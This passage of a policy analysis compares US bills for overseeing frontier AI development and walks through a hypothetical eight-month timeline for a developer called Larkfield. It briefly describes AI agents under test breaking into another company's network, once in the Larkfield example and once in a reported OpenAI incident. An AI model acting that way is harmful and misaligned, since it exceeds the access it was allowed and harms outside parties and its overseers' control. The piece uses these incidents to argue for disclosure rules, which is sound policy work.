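Trump and many in the industry fear that regulation will slow American companies and help China. Supporters of compulsory review reply that the government already stops models when it wants to. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, rejects a standing government veto over which models reach the market, which it says "is already the status quo". It proposes building independent oversight into development, through CAISI or private verification organisations, and bringing in agencies with access to classified information. After the events of June, the supporters' reply is persuasive against anyone who thinks the alternative to compulsory review is no interference, but less so against someone who wants the government to give up its power to stop models altogether.

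Schiff answers that companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. The matching pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that rivals can sometimes agree on their own, but neither has much protection if the other quietly gives its evaluators less access.

Anthropic's draft would let companies pay private evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the result. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still be lenient. The September letter to the Senate asked for compulsory, independent audits before both internal and external deployment. If the government assigned evaluators to companies, they would have even less reason to be lenient, but a company might have to open its most sensitive systems to people it didn't trust.

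Critics also disagree about how a federal law should affect state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants one national standard because he says conflicting state rules cost small companies most. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia opposes a three-year ban on state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both positions. According to ARI, the July FRONTIER Act would have displaced state rules at once, while its private audit system would have taken years to set up. The revised bill would displace only weaker state laws.

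This dispute matters for early disclosure because California already collects confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. If Congress overrode that requirement before a federal replacement was working, officials would temporarily know less about models in development. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, so it would have to be timed carefully to avoid this gap.

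Critics can also object that the damage thresholds are too high. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Defenders can answer that the thresholds concern what a model could foreseeably do, so officials need not wait for a disaster. But a judge who has seen only minor break-ins may doubt that a catastrophe is imminent. A high threshold makes more sense for stopping a project than for reporting an incident, since reporting puts little burden on the company and small incidents can reveal a larger danger.

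Any of these bills will probably need Republican votes. From January the Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 and have at least 259 seats in the House. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, overriding the veto will take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Of the three congressional bills, the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the other two have none.

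### Eight months at Larkfield

In this hypothetical example, Larkfield's next project lasts eight 30-day months. Pre-training begins on day 1. On day 110, in month 4, an agent under test breaks into another company's network and does little damage. Staff start using the model on day 121, the first day of month 5. Training continues, and on day 160 the model's score on hacking tasks reaches 60%, up from 40%. Trusted partners get the model on day 211, and the public gets it on day 240.

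If officials use the full 30 days before the partner release, they receive the model on day 181, when staff have already been using it for 60 days. Unless Larkfield volunteers information earlier, officials learn of the break-in at least 71 days late. Further training after the official tests could also change the model before its public release.

A rolling disclosure plan could combine regular updates, checkpoints between stages and agreed limits on change. Before training, Larkfield would give officials its design, its expected test scores and a list of events that it would report within 72 hours. It would then send monthly updates and notify officials before staff began using the model. In return, officials would promise to comment within ten working days, but the plan still wouldn't let them stop the project.

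| | Training starts, month 1 | Break-in during a test, month 4 | Internal use, month 5 | Higher hacking score, month 6 | Release, month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day window | Only if Larkfield asks | No | No | No | Officials have the model in month 7 |
| MONITOR Act | Not through the licence | Not through the licence | Not through the licence | Only when Larkfield seeks approval | Larkfield needs approval |
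| SAFE AI Act draft | Possibly, through limits on inputs | Probably, because evaluators are on site | Government tests come first | Yes, if it breaks a limit on growth | Government tests; possible block |
| FRONTIER Act | No routine report | A report, if the incident counts as critical | Large developers report catastrophic risks | A report, if it creates a catastrophic risk | Public transparency report |
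| Anthropic's draft | No routine report | A report, if the incident counts as major | Outside evaluators may examine it | Outside evaluators may find it | Public report |
| Rolling disclosure plan | Plan and forecasts | Notice within 72 hours | Notice beforehand | Notice within 72 hours | Final update |

The SAFE draft and the rolling plan cover the most stages. Under the SAFE draft, officials have their own staff on site and can eventually block the release. The rolling plan needs fewer officials and could start without a new law, but it depends on Larkfield's honesty. A legal duty to report would strengthen it, because under a purely voluntary plan Larkfield would face no consequences for hiding a break-in unless someone found out. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so hiding a reportable break-in for 71 days could cost Larkfield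 $71 million.

Even if Larkfield is honest, it can report only what it knows. If it took a week to realise that its own agent was behind the break-in, as OpenAI did in July, it would find out on day 117. It could then wait until day 120 to tell officials and still keep its promise, one day before its staff started using the model.
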